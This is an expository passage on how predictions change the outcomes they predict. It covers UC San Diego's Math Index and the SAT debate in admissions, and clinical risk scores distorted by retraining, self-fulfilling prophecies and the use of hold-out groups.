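San Diego's findings and the systemwide ones concern different outcomes, so they don't contradict each other. A first-year average covers the courses a student chose, and students who are weak in mathematics can often avoid mathematics courses. The Daily Bruin reports that the share of first-year students who failed, withdrew from or got a D in introductory mathematics rose from 13% in 2020–21 to 18% in 2025–26. These courses make up only about 5% of first-year students' lower-division enrolments, and grades in other courses were stable.

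The task force had warned that dropping the tests could lower first-year grades and the share of students who return for a second year. Zinshteyn (2026) points out in *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* that neither fell. Retention has reached a record 93%, and a record 74% of the 2021 entrants graduated within four years. The rise in first-year grades is weaker evidence, because university grades can inflate too. But the graduation figures make it hard to argue that the university as a whole has been admitting students who cannot cope.

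An older study, *High School GPAs and ACT Scores as Predictors of College Completion* (Allensworth and Clark, 2020), also favours grades. It followed about 55,000 graduates of Chicago's public schools who had started at four-year colleges, and found that high school grades predicted graduation about five times as strongly as ACT scores did. This may be because a grade average reflects years of turning up and handing in work, which a degree also requires. Students who find this hard can't easily fake it, so grades partly meet Spence's condition for an informative signal.

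The students in that study left school between 2006 and 2009, before much of the recent grade inflation and long before chatbots could do homework. The study also found that students with the same grades graduated at very different rates depending on which high school they had attended. UC San Diego has tried to use this kind of information.

### A cutoff that changed little

San Diego's admissions office first tried to fix the problem using the grades it already had. For the 2025 intake, it calculated each applicant's average in mathematics alone. Applicants with fairly low overall scores who wanted a degree requiring calculus could be refused an offer because of a low mathematics average. The office also somewhat raised the standard for applicants from high-need schools. It estimates that several hundred people did not get an offer as a result.

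The remedial group grew from 916 students to 921, but its share of the class fell from 12.5% to 11.8% because the class grew faster. Fewer of these students came from high-need schools, so the number from other schools must have risen.

This result is unsurprising given a correlation of 0.25. Suppose that 12% of entrants need remedial mathematics, and that grades and preparation are normally distributed. If the university turned away the 10% of entrants with the lowest mathematics grades and admitted students like the other 90% in their place, the share needing remedial mathematics would fall only to about 11%. Most of those turned away would have been ready, and most of the unprepared students would still get in.

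### The Math Index

The workgroup then proposed a *Math Index*, the estimated probability that an applicant would place into Math 2 or 3B. It comes from a regression fitted to students who have already enrolled, and it uses:

- grades in the three basic high school mathematics courses
- the number, level and topics of any further mathematics courses, and the average grade in them
- the last year in which the applicant took mathematics
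- the applicant's overall grade average
- the high school the applicant attended.

The first version used placements from 2023 and 2024, with 2025 held back as a check. The workgroup included each student's high school because students with similar transcripts placed very differently depending on which school they attended. It estimated the probability that all schools grade to the same standard at less than 0.01%.

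The index applies only to applicants whose chosen degree requires calculus and who haven't already shown they are ready, for example through an Advanced Placement exam. The campus could reject every applicant whose index is above some cutoff, or admit people as before while keeping a running total of expected remedial students. An applicant with a 25% chance of enrolling and an index of 0.6 would add 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 to the total. The workgroup wanted no more than 300 students in the two remedial courses in 2026–27.

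San Diego would refit the index every year. If a school starts giving all its pupils higher grades, a refit can lower the value of an A from that school, much as the university in the model corrected its intercept. But no refit can distinguish two applicants from the same school with identical transcripts full of As. Whether the index stabilizes under yearly refitting also depends on how strongly applicants respond.

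Some responses would be welcome, since an applicant who takes mathematics in the final year of school to improve their index will probably also arrive better prepared. An unwelcome response would be to avoid the index by applying for a degree without calculus and trying to switch later.

The workgroup also warned about selection bias. If San Diego rejects applicants with a high index, it will never learn which of them would have placed well. With a strict cutoff, later versions of the index would have no data from above it. With a running total, some applicants with a high index would still get in, but probably because the readers saw something impressive that isn't in the regression. Their results would make similar transcripts look safer than they are.

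To measure the bias, the workgroup suggested admitting a small random sample of applicants without using the index and comparing their placements with everyone else's. Campus policy allows such an experiment for up to 2% of admitted students. This is a good idea that few institutions try, but with about 7,800 entrants and a quarter of offers accepted, 2% of offers would bring in only about 150 students a year. Many of them would have got in under the index anyway, so it could take several years to learn much about the applicants the index rejects.

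The workgroup planned to use the index for the first time in choosing the 2026 intake. The best available figure for that intake is weak, because its source, The College Investor's *UC San Diego's Remedial Math Class Is Full* (2026), relies on a screenshot of the campus booking system that somebody posted on Reddit in September. The screenshot shows 190 places in Math 2, all taken, and 175 students on waiting lists. That makes about 365 students, compared with the 665 whom the campus placed in Math 2 a year earlier. If the figures are comparable, the number has fallen sharply but still exceeds the target of 300 for Math 2 and Math 3B combined.

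The fall would also be hard to credit to the index, because the workgroup had recommended taking fewer students from high-need schools, which would shrink Math 2 even if the index predicted nothing. For 2026, San Diego admitted 699 fewer Latino students and 642 more Asian students from California than the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC accepts record number of Californians* (2026). These totals don't show whether the index, the policy on schools or a change in who applied was responsible.

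### Changing schools in Texas

An index that depends on the applicant's high school gives families a reason to choose a school with admissions in mind, and they are known to do this. From 1998, Texas guaranteed everyone graduating in the top 10% of their high school class a place at any public university in the state, even the most selective. A pupil could therefore improve their chances by attending a school with weaker classmates, without learning anything more.

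Cullen, Long and Reback (2013), in *Jockeying for Position*, studied which schools pupils moved to between eighth and tenth grade in the three years before and after the change. They concentrated on pupils who could improve their chances of finishing in the top 10% by switching to a different school within reach. As many as 25% of these pupils chose a different high school because of the rule. Those who did tended to go to their neighbourhood school instead of a more competitive magnet school, which selects pupils from a wider area.

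This shows people responding to an admissions rule more clearly than anything in the California data, because the rule began on a known date and the researchers could calculate in advance how its incentive differed between pupils. The 25% is an upper figure for a small group, so the plan did not empty the magnet schools. But the pupils who moved usually took top-10% places from minority pupils, which slightly reduced the minority share that the plan was meant to increase.

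The University of California creates a similar incentive, because its readers compare applicants with others from the same school and the university gives priority to pupils in the top 9% of their class. The Math Index creates the opposite incentive, since it favours applicants from schools whose graduates have placed well. A family that wants a place on an engineering degree would have to weigh these incentives against each other.

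### Coaching and the validity of tests

People who want the SAT back often say it is harder to manipulate than grades. Its critics point to the large test-preparation industry. Research suggests that coaching raises scores, but by much less than the companies selling it have claimed.

Powers and Rock (1999), in *Effects of Coaching on SAT I*, surveyed more than 4,000 test takers, of whom about 500 had taken a coaching course outside school. The coached students gained about 8 points more than similar uncoached students on the verbal section and 18 more on mathematics, each scored from 200 to 800. Briggs (2009) reviewed this and later work in *Preparation for College Admission Exams* and put the total benefit at around 30 points. Most of these studies are observational, and families who pay for coaching differ from others in other ways, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers adjusted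 for those differences.

Gains of this size can reduce a predictor's validity only slightly. Suppose that scores on a section have a standard deviation of 100 and a correlation of 0.50 with later grades, and that half the applicants then gain 30 points from coaching that teaches them nothing useful. The correlation falls only to 0.49. As with faked personality tests, the effect on applicants near a cutoff can be much larger than the effect on validity.

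Some coaching may also teach useful things. Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar (1998) randomly assigned people in Israel to coaching for the national university entrance test. In *The Effect of Coaching on the Predictive Validity of Scholastic Aptitude Tests*, they report that coaching raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation without making the scores less valid or biasing predictions against uncoached people.

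The University of California's own records support this. The task force found that between 2007 and its report in 2020, test scores came to explain more of the variation in students' results, while high school grades came to explain less. Test scores counted toward admission throughout that period, so the high stakes had not destroyed their predictive value. Range restriction could account for part of the change, because grades vary less as more applicants approach the top of the scale. The change is also hard to reconcile with Kurlaender's finding that grades have kept their predictive power over the last 15 years. The two studies cover different periods and groups of entrants, which may explain some of the disagreement.

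### The dispute before the Regents

By the autumn of 2026, more than 3,000 of the university's faculty had signed open letters asking for the tests to return. On 17 November, two economists argued opposite sides before the Regents. The Los Angeles Times' *The Ivy League brought back the SAT. Should UC follow?* (2026) describes the exchange.

John Friedman of Brown University presented data from 12 elite private colleges. Students at these colleges who had scored 1600 on the SAT earned first-year grade averages 0.43 points higher than those who had scored 1200, roughly the difference between a B-plus and an A-minus. The gap remained among students of the same race, gender and family income. Friedman compared the test to a thermometer, which measures a fever but does not cause it, and said that grade inflation had made high school averages less useful.

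Jesse Rothstein of UC Berkeley replied that the SAT adds only a little to what grades predict and that much of what it measures is family background. According to the Daily Bruin's report on the same meeting, *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity* (2026), he said that the test turns background, which the university would not want to use directly, into something that merely looks meritocratic. His earlier paper, *College Performance Predictions and the SAT* (2004), used the university's own data and found that much of the test's predictive power came from its correlation with the make-up of applicants' high schools.

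The two are partly describing different populations. At the colleges Friedman studied, almost everyone has excellent grades, so grades can't distinguish students and a test looks more predictive by comparison. City Journal's *Which Colleges Need Standardized Tests the Most?* gives a similar explanation for why elite colleges have more use for tests than others do. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System*, which studied students who entered a large urban system between 2010 and 2019, reports results contrary to those from elite private colleges.

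The University of California includes both kinds of institution. Berkeley and UCLA admit about one applicant in ten, while Merced admits nearly everyone who meets the minimum requirements. A test could easily be useful at Berkeley but add almost nothing at Merced. It could also be more useful for choosing engineering students than for the university as a whole, because the decline is concentrated in mathematics.

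Better prediction of grades would not settle whom to admit, because it does not measure how much an applicant would benefit from attending. Someone likely to get low grades at San Diego may still do better there than anywhere else. Chalkbeat's *What the internet backlash over remedial math at UC San Diego misses* (2025) describes the work of Zachary Bleemer, a Princeton economist who studied an earlier policy that admitted people to some of the university's campuses on class rank, whatever their SAT scores. These students got lower grades than their classmates and graduated less often. But compared with nearly identical applicants who had just missed the cutoff, they were several percentage points more likely to graduate on time and later earned several thousand dollars more a year.

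This weakens the San Diego workgroup's claim that admitting unprepared students harms them, although the students Bleemer studied enrolled in the early 2000s and may have been better prepared than today's Math 2 students. It doesn't address the workgroup's other concern, that the campus can teach only so many remedial classes. Few if any students who placed into Math 2 have completed an engineering degree, though not many have attempted one.

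The faculty's admissions board will report on testing by 12 February 2027, and the Academic Senate will send the Regents a recommendation by June. One option is the Smarter Balanced test, which California already gives to all public-school eleventh-graders. Rothstein told the Regents that it could predict about as well as the SAT, with less evidence of a link to social background.

That record comes from years when the test had no bearing on university admission. Brazil's national exam became more informative when its stakes rose, but it also widened the gap between private and public schools. California can't assume that its own test would become more informative without widening that gap too. If the test counted for admission, schools and families would also have a reason to raise its scores, and the state would lose one of the few measures that can show whether school grades are inflating.

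## Clinical risk scores: predictions that prevent what they predict

When a doctor treats a patient because of a high risk score, the treatment may prevent the outcome the score predicted, so the score can stop matching outcomes. In hiring and admissions, gaming and selection tend to obscure this effect, but in medicine it often occurs without them. Patients have little reason to fake their age or a blood test, and a hospital can usually see what happened to everyone it scored, including those it didn't treat.

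### Retraining on treated patients

Suppose a group of surgical patients has a 40% risk of a complication, and a drug halves this risk. The hospital gives the drug to anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The hospital's risk score correctly predicts 40% for this group, so they all get the drug, and only 20% of them have the complication.

The score now seems to predict twice the true risk. The hospital retrains it on the new records, and it then predicts 20%. Doctors therefore stop giving the drug, the complication rate returns to 40%, and after the next retraining doctors start giving the drug again.

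| Version of the score | Predicted risk | Drug given? | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| First refit | 20% | No | 40% |
| Second refit | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| Third refit | 20% | No | 40% |

Every refit describes the latest data correctly, but its predictions look wrong once the hospital uses them. If the hospital sees 1,000 such patients a year and retrains annually, then in each year without the drug it has 200 complications that it would have avoided by keeping the original score.

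No stable prediction exists in this example, because any prediction above 30% leads to a rate of 20% and any other prediction leads to a rate of 40%. Fitting the score to all past data, which steadied the university's formula, doesn't help much. The prediction stays close to 30%, but it keeps rising just above the threshold and falling back to it, so patients still get the drug only every other year.

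A manager planning beds needs to know that 20% of these patients will have the complication under present care, while a doctor deciding whether to give the drug needs to know that 40% would have it without it. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) write what the original score estimates as E[Y | X], the average outcome Y for patients with features X. A refitted score instead estimates E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)], where do(ρ₀) means that the hospital has calculated the old score ρ₀ and given it to doctors. But the hospital then replaces ρ₀ with the new score, so the conditions under which the new score was right no longer hold.

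Liley and colleagues also study doctors who increase treatment gradually as the score rises. Successive refits then give scores alternately above and below a single stable value. Like the university's weights, the scores either converge or end up alternating between two values, depending on how strongly doctors respond.

Even if a score converges, patients may get the wrong treatment. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The score might settle at 30%, which prompts a moderate treatment that lowers the risk to 30%. The prediction is accurate, but the patient gets milder treatment than a risk of 50% would justify.

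When a score uses many predictors, the error can be hard to notice. In another of Liley and colleagues' examples, a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission. The first score gives the drug a large weight, so doctors take patients off the drug. The next score underestimates the drug's danger because it uses the prescriptions patients had when the hospital scored them, and many of those patients soon stopped taking the drug.

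### Simulations and real scores

In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh drew attention to this problem in medicine. They argue that the better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate, and that refitting may not be the best response.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Specificity here is the share of survivors whom the model correctly does not flag, so the retrained model would raise more false alarms.

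In a second scenario, the hospital used a model to predict acute kidney injury and later built one to predict death. The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, even though the hospital had never used one before. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, a summary from the lead researcher's institution, explains that preventing a complication can also prevent a death that would have followed it. A successful model can therefore distort the records a hospital uses to build others.

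These figures come from simulations, which depend on assumptions about how often doctors act on a prediction and how well the treatment works. They show how much damage retraining could do, but not how much it has done in hospitals.

Few measurements come from scores in real use, and these seldom separate the effect of acting on a score from other changes. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while mortality had fallen to 2.8%.

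We would expect this pattern if surgeons were using the score to prevent deaths, but surgery and anaesthesia were also improving, which could explain the fall in mortality by itself. Van Calster and colleagues also report a study of kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals, in which models built on data from 2003 increasingly overestimated the risk up to 2012. The researchers tested these models only on past records, so doctors' responses to the predictions can't explain the growing overestimate.

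*Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on evaluating medical AI, reflects the same gap in the evidence. Its evidence that models deteriorate when the patients change comes from a study that followed four models across 1.83 million records, while its evidence that they deteriorate when people act on the predictions comes from a simulation of 130,000 intensive care admissions.

One reason for the gap may be that hospitals rarely retrain their models. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed publications on 56 models in clinical use and found that only 13% had been updated after their introduction. The danger of repeated retraining is well established in theory, but few hospitals have published data showing how often it happens.

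### Predictions that make themselves come true

In the surgical example, a high predicted risk led doctors to treat. Sometimes a high predicted risk instead leads doctors to withhold treatment, because the treatment is scarce or burdensome and seems unlikely to help, and the prediction can then cause the outcome it predicts.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and a model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO, and they die. The retrained model then predicts 0% survival, which makes the exclusion look even more reasonable. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's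 data won't show it.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy rises. Its main example is a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted survival. This withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, who would have benefited because those tumours respond better to it.

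For instance, suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 60% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 40% chance with radiotherapy but only 25% without it. The model learns the 60% and 40% survival rates from the old records. Once the centre follows it, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 25%, and average survival falls from 50% to 42.5%.

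Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example, the new policy raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.68 because it moves the two groups further apart, which makes survivors easier to identify.

The model's *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, does get worse, since it predicts 40% survival for a group in which 25% survive. Retraining removes this warning sign, although the rule still shortens patients' lives. The new model predicts 25%, the centre continues to withhold radiotherapy, and 25% survive, so the rule is now stable and well calibrated.

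### What a change in accuracy means

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC means that patients are better off. They assume two groups of patients, a previous policy of treating either everyone or no one, and a mix of patients that stays the same. The new rule then changes the treatment of only one group. If the AUC rises, the outcomes of the two groups have moved further apart, which can be a benefit or a harm depending on which group's treatment changed.

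| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The surgical patients belong in the last row. If a low-risk group has a complication rate of 10%, the drug lowers the AUC by preventing complications in the high-risk group, which narrows the gap between the two groups from 30 percentage points to 10.

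Stable calibration is not reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it has not changed anyone's treatment or it has changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. This is because if a group's average outcome equals the same prediction at both times, that average has not changed.

Accuracy in use is therefore poor evidence about whether a rule helps patients. For example, a widely used sepsis model performed poorly in an outside evaluation. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that this could mean either that the model generalizes badly or that doctors were acting on it successfully. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations, because a decline in accuracy is more likely to be a sign of success when clinicians usually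 follow them. This record can't settle the question, since doctors could be following bad advice.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. Such monitoring would have recorded the cancer centre's higher AUC as an improvement.

### Recording treatment and predicting without it

One fix is to predict what would happen to a patient without treatment, using records of who received it. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues argue in a reply to Lenert and colleagues (*Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*) that adding treatment to the model as one more variable is not enough. The analyst needs an explicit method of causal inference, because the patients doctors treat differ from those they don't.

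Retraining the score only on untreated patients can bias it, because they are not a random sample. Suppose that half the surgical patients look well and have a 30% risk without the drug, while the other half look ill and have a 50% risk. Doctors use their own judgement and give the drug only to patients who look ill, which lowers their risk to 25%. A score fitted to the untreated patients would predict 30% instead of the correct average of 40%. Since 30% is not above the threshold, the score would no longer recommend the drug for anyone.

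If the records show which patients looked ill, the analyst can estimate the risk separately for those who did and those who didn't. But every patient who looked ill got the drug, so the records contain no direct evidence of their risk without it. The analyst has to take the drug's effect from another source, such as an earlier trial. If the drug halves the risk, their rate of 25% with it implies 50% without it, and the average for the whole group is again 40%.

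Real records are seldom this simple, because patients may start treatment at any time between the prediction and the outcome, and doctors often act on impressions that they don't write down. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) say in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that most British healthcare settings lack the digital systems to record every relevant intervention. Even a complete record would not show how much the score had influenced each decision.

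Where the data are good enough, this approach can estimate each patient's risk both with and without treatment. The cancer centre needed this comparison because its model predicted survival correctly from the old records, but survival under the old policy did not show who benefited from radiotherapy.

Liley and colleagues mention that specifying exactly what doctors must do at each score would also make the effect of treatment known. This takes away doctors' discretion and may bring the score under the rules for medical devices.

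### Hold-out groups and trials

A hospital can avoid much of this modelling by keeping a *hold-out group*, a random set of patients for whom it does not calculate the score. Doctors treat these patients as if the score didn't exist, and the hospital retrains the score only on these patients' results. The random sample that San Diego proposed to admit without its Math Index would serve a similar purpose.

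Suppose the hospital holds out 100 of its 1,000 surgical patients each year, and their doctors would not give the drug without a high score. About 40 of the 100 have the complication, so the retrained score still predicts 40%, and the other 900 patients keep getting the drug. The holdout causes about 20 extra complications a year, compared with an average of 100 under ordinary retraining. Never retraining would cause no extra complications as long as the underlying risk stayed the same, but EuroSCORE shows how far a score can drift in ten years.

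A larger hold-out group makes the new score more accurate for everyone else, but leaves more patients without a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate the best hold-out size for a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies between updates, they recommend holding out about 10,000, or 2.6%, based partly on synthetic data. Under common assumptions about how accuracy improves with more data, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a population four times as large needs a hold-out group only twice as large.

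Doctors who treat patients both inside and outside the hold-out group may learn what the score tends to flag and apply that knowledge to the hold-out patients. To prevent this, a health service can randomize whole hospitals or practices instead of individual patients. The hold-out group may then be less representative, because hospitals differ in their patients and standards of care.

A hold-out group keeps the prediction correct, but the hospital also needs to know whether using the score helps patients. It can find out by comparing the group's outcomes with everyone else's, as in a trial. At the cancer centre, such a comparison would have shown 42.5% of patients surviving under the new rule and 50% under the old one, despite the higher AUC. Chislett and colleagues mention a Welsh trial of a score for emergency admissions that used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which practices start using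 the score at different, randomly chosen times.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test of whether a model is safe to use to be a trial that randomizes caregivers or hospitals. If researchers simply compared outcomes before and after the model's introduction, they could mistake the effect of other changes in care for the effect of the model. But Balcarcel and colleagues warn that trials can take several years, by which time the patients, the treatments and the model may all have changed.

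### Is it ethical to withhold a score?

A doctor is supposed to do what is best for the patient, and a patient who knew that a useful score existed would expect the doctor to look at it. Using a hold-out group means withholding this benefit from some patients for the sake of others, possibly without telling them.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that it can be unethical not to have a hold-out group. Without one, a score that goes out of date or learns from treated patients misleads doctors about every patient, whereas a hold-out group limits the harm to a small number of people. They prove that in a large population this harm is eventually smaller than the harm from the alternatives. The proof assumes that the underlying risk keeps changing and that no other method can track it closely, so it is weaker where good treatment records exist. It also adds up harm across patients, which does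 not address the objection that a doctor has a duty to each of them.

Chislett and colleagues add that patients in the hold-out group can still get every treatment and their doctor's own assessment. But the score would not be worth maintaining if doctors usually made the same decisions without it. The more useful the score is, the more patients in the hold-out group are harmed by not having it.

Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a score fitted to them could be wrong for everyone else. Randomizing whole hospitals lets each doctor treat all their patients alike, but the quality of care then depends on where a patient lives.

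Medical trials usually rely on *equipoise*, which means that doctors are uncertain which option is better. They have this uncertainty when a hospital first introduces a score, so withholding it from some patients is easiest to justify then. Once a trial has shown that the score helps, doctors are no longer uncertain, but the score still needs updating. Chislett and colleagues argue that a hold-out group then serves to maintain a working system rather than to test whether it works. That is a reason to accept some harm to the people in the group, but it doesn't reduce the harm.

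Chislett and colleagues therefore judge each score by the harm a patient could suffer without it. They think a hold-out group could be acceptable for SPARRA, a Scottish score that predicts the risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year. General practitioners consider many things besides the score, and any harm from not seeing it is likely to be small and slow to develop. They reject a hold-out group for the Epic Sepsis Model, which assesses hospital patients every 15 minutes and alerts staff to possible sepsis. A missed alert could lead to a death, and many of these patients are too ill to give meaningful consent. A hospital that uses such a model has to find another way to update it, or accept that its predictions may become less accurate.
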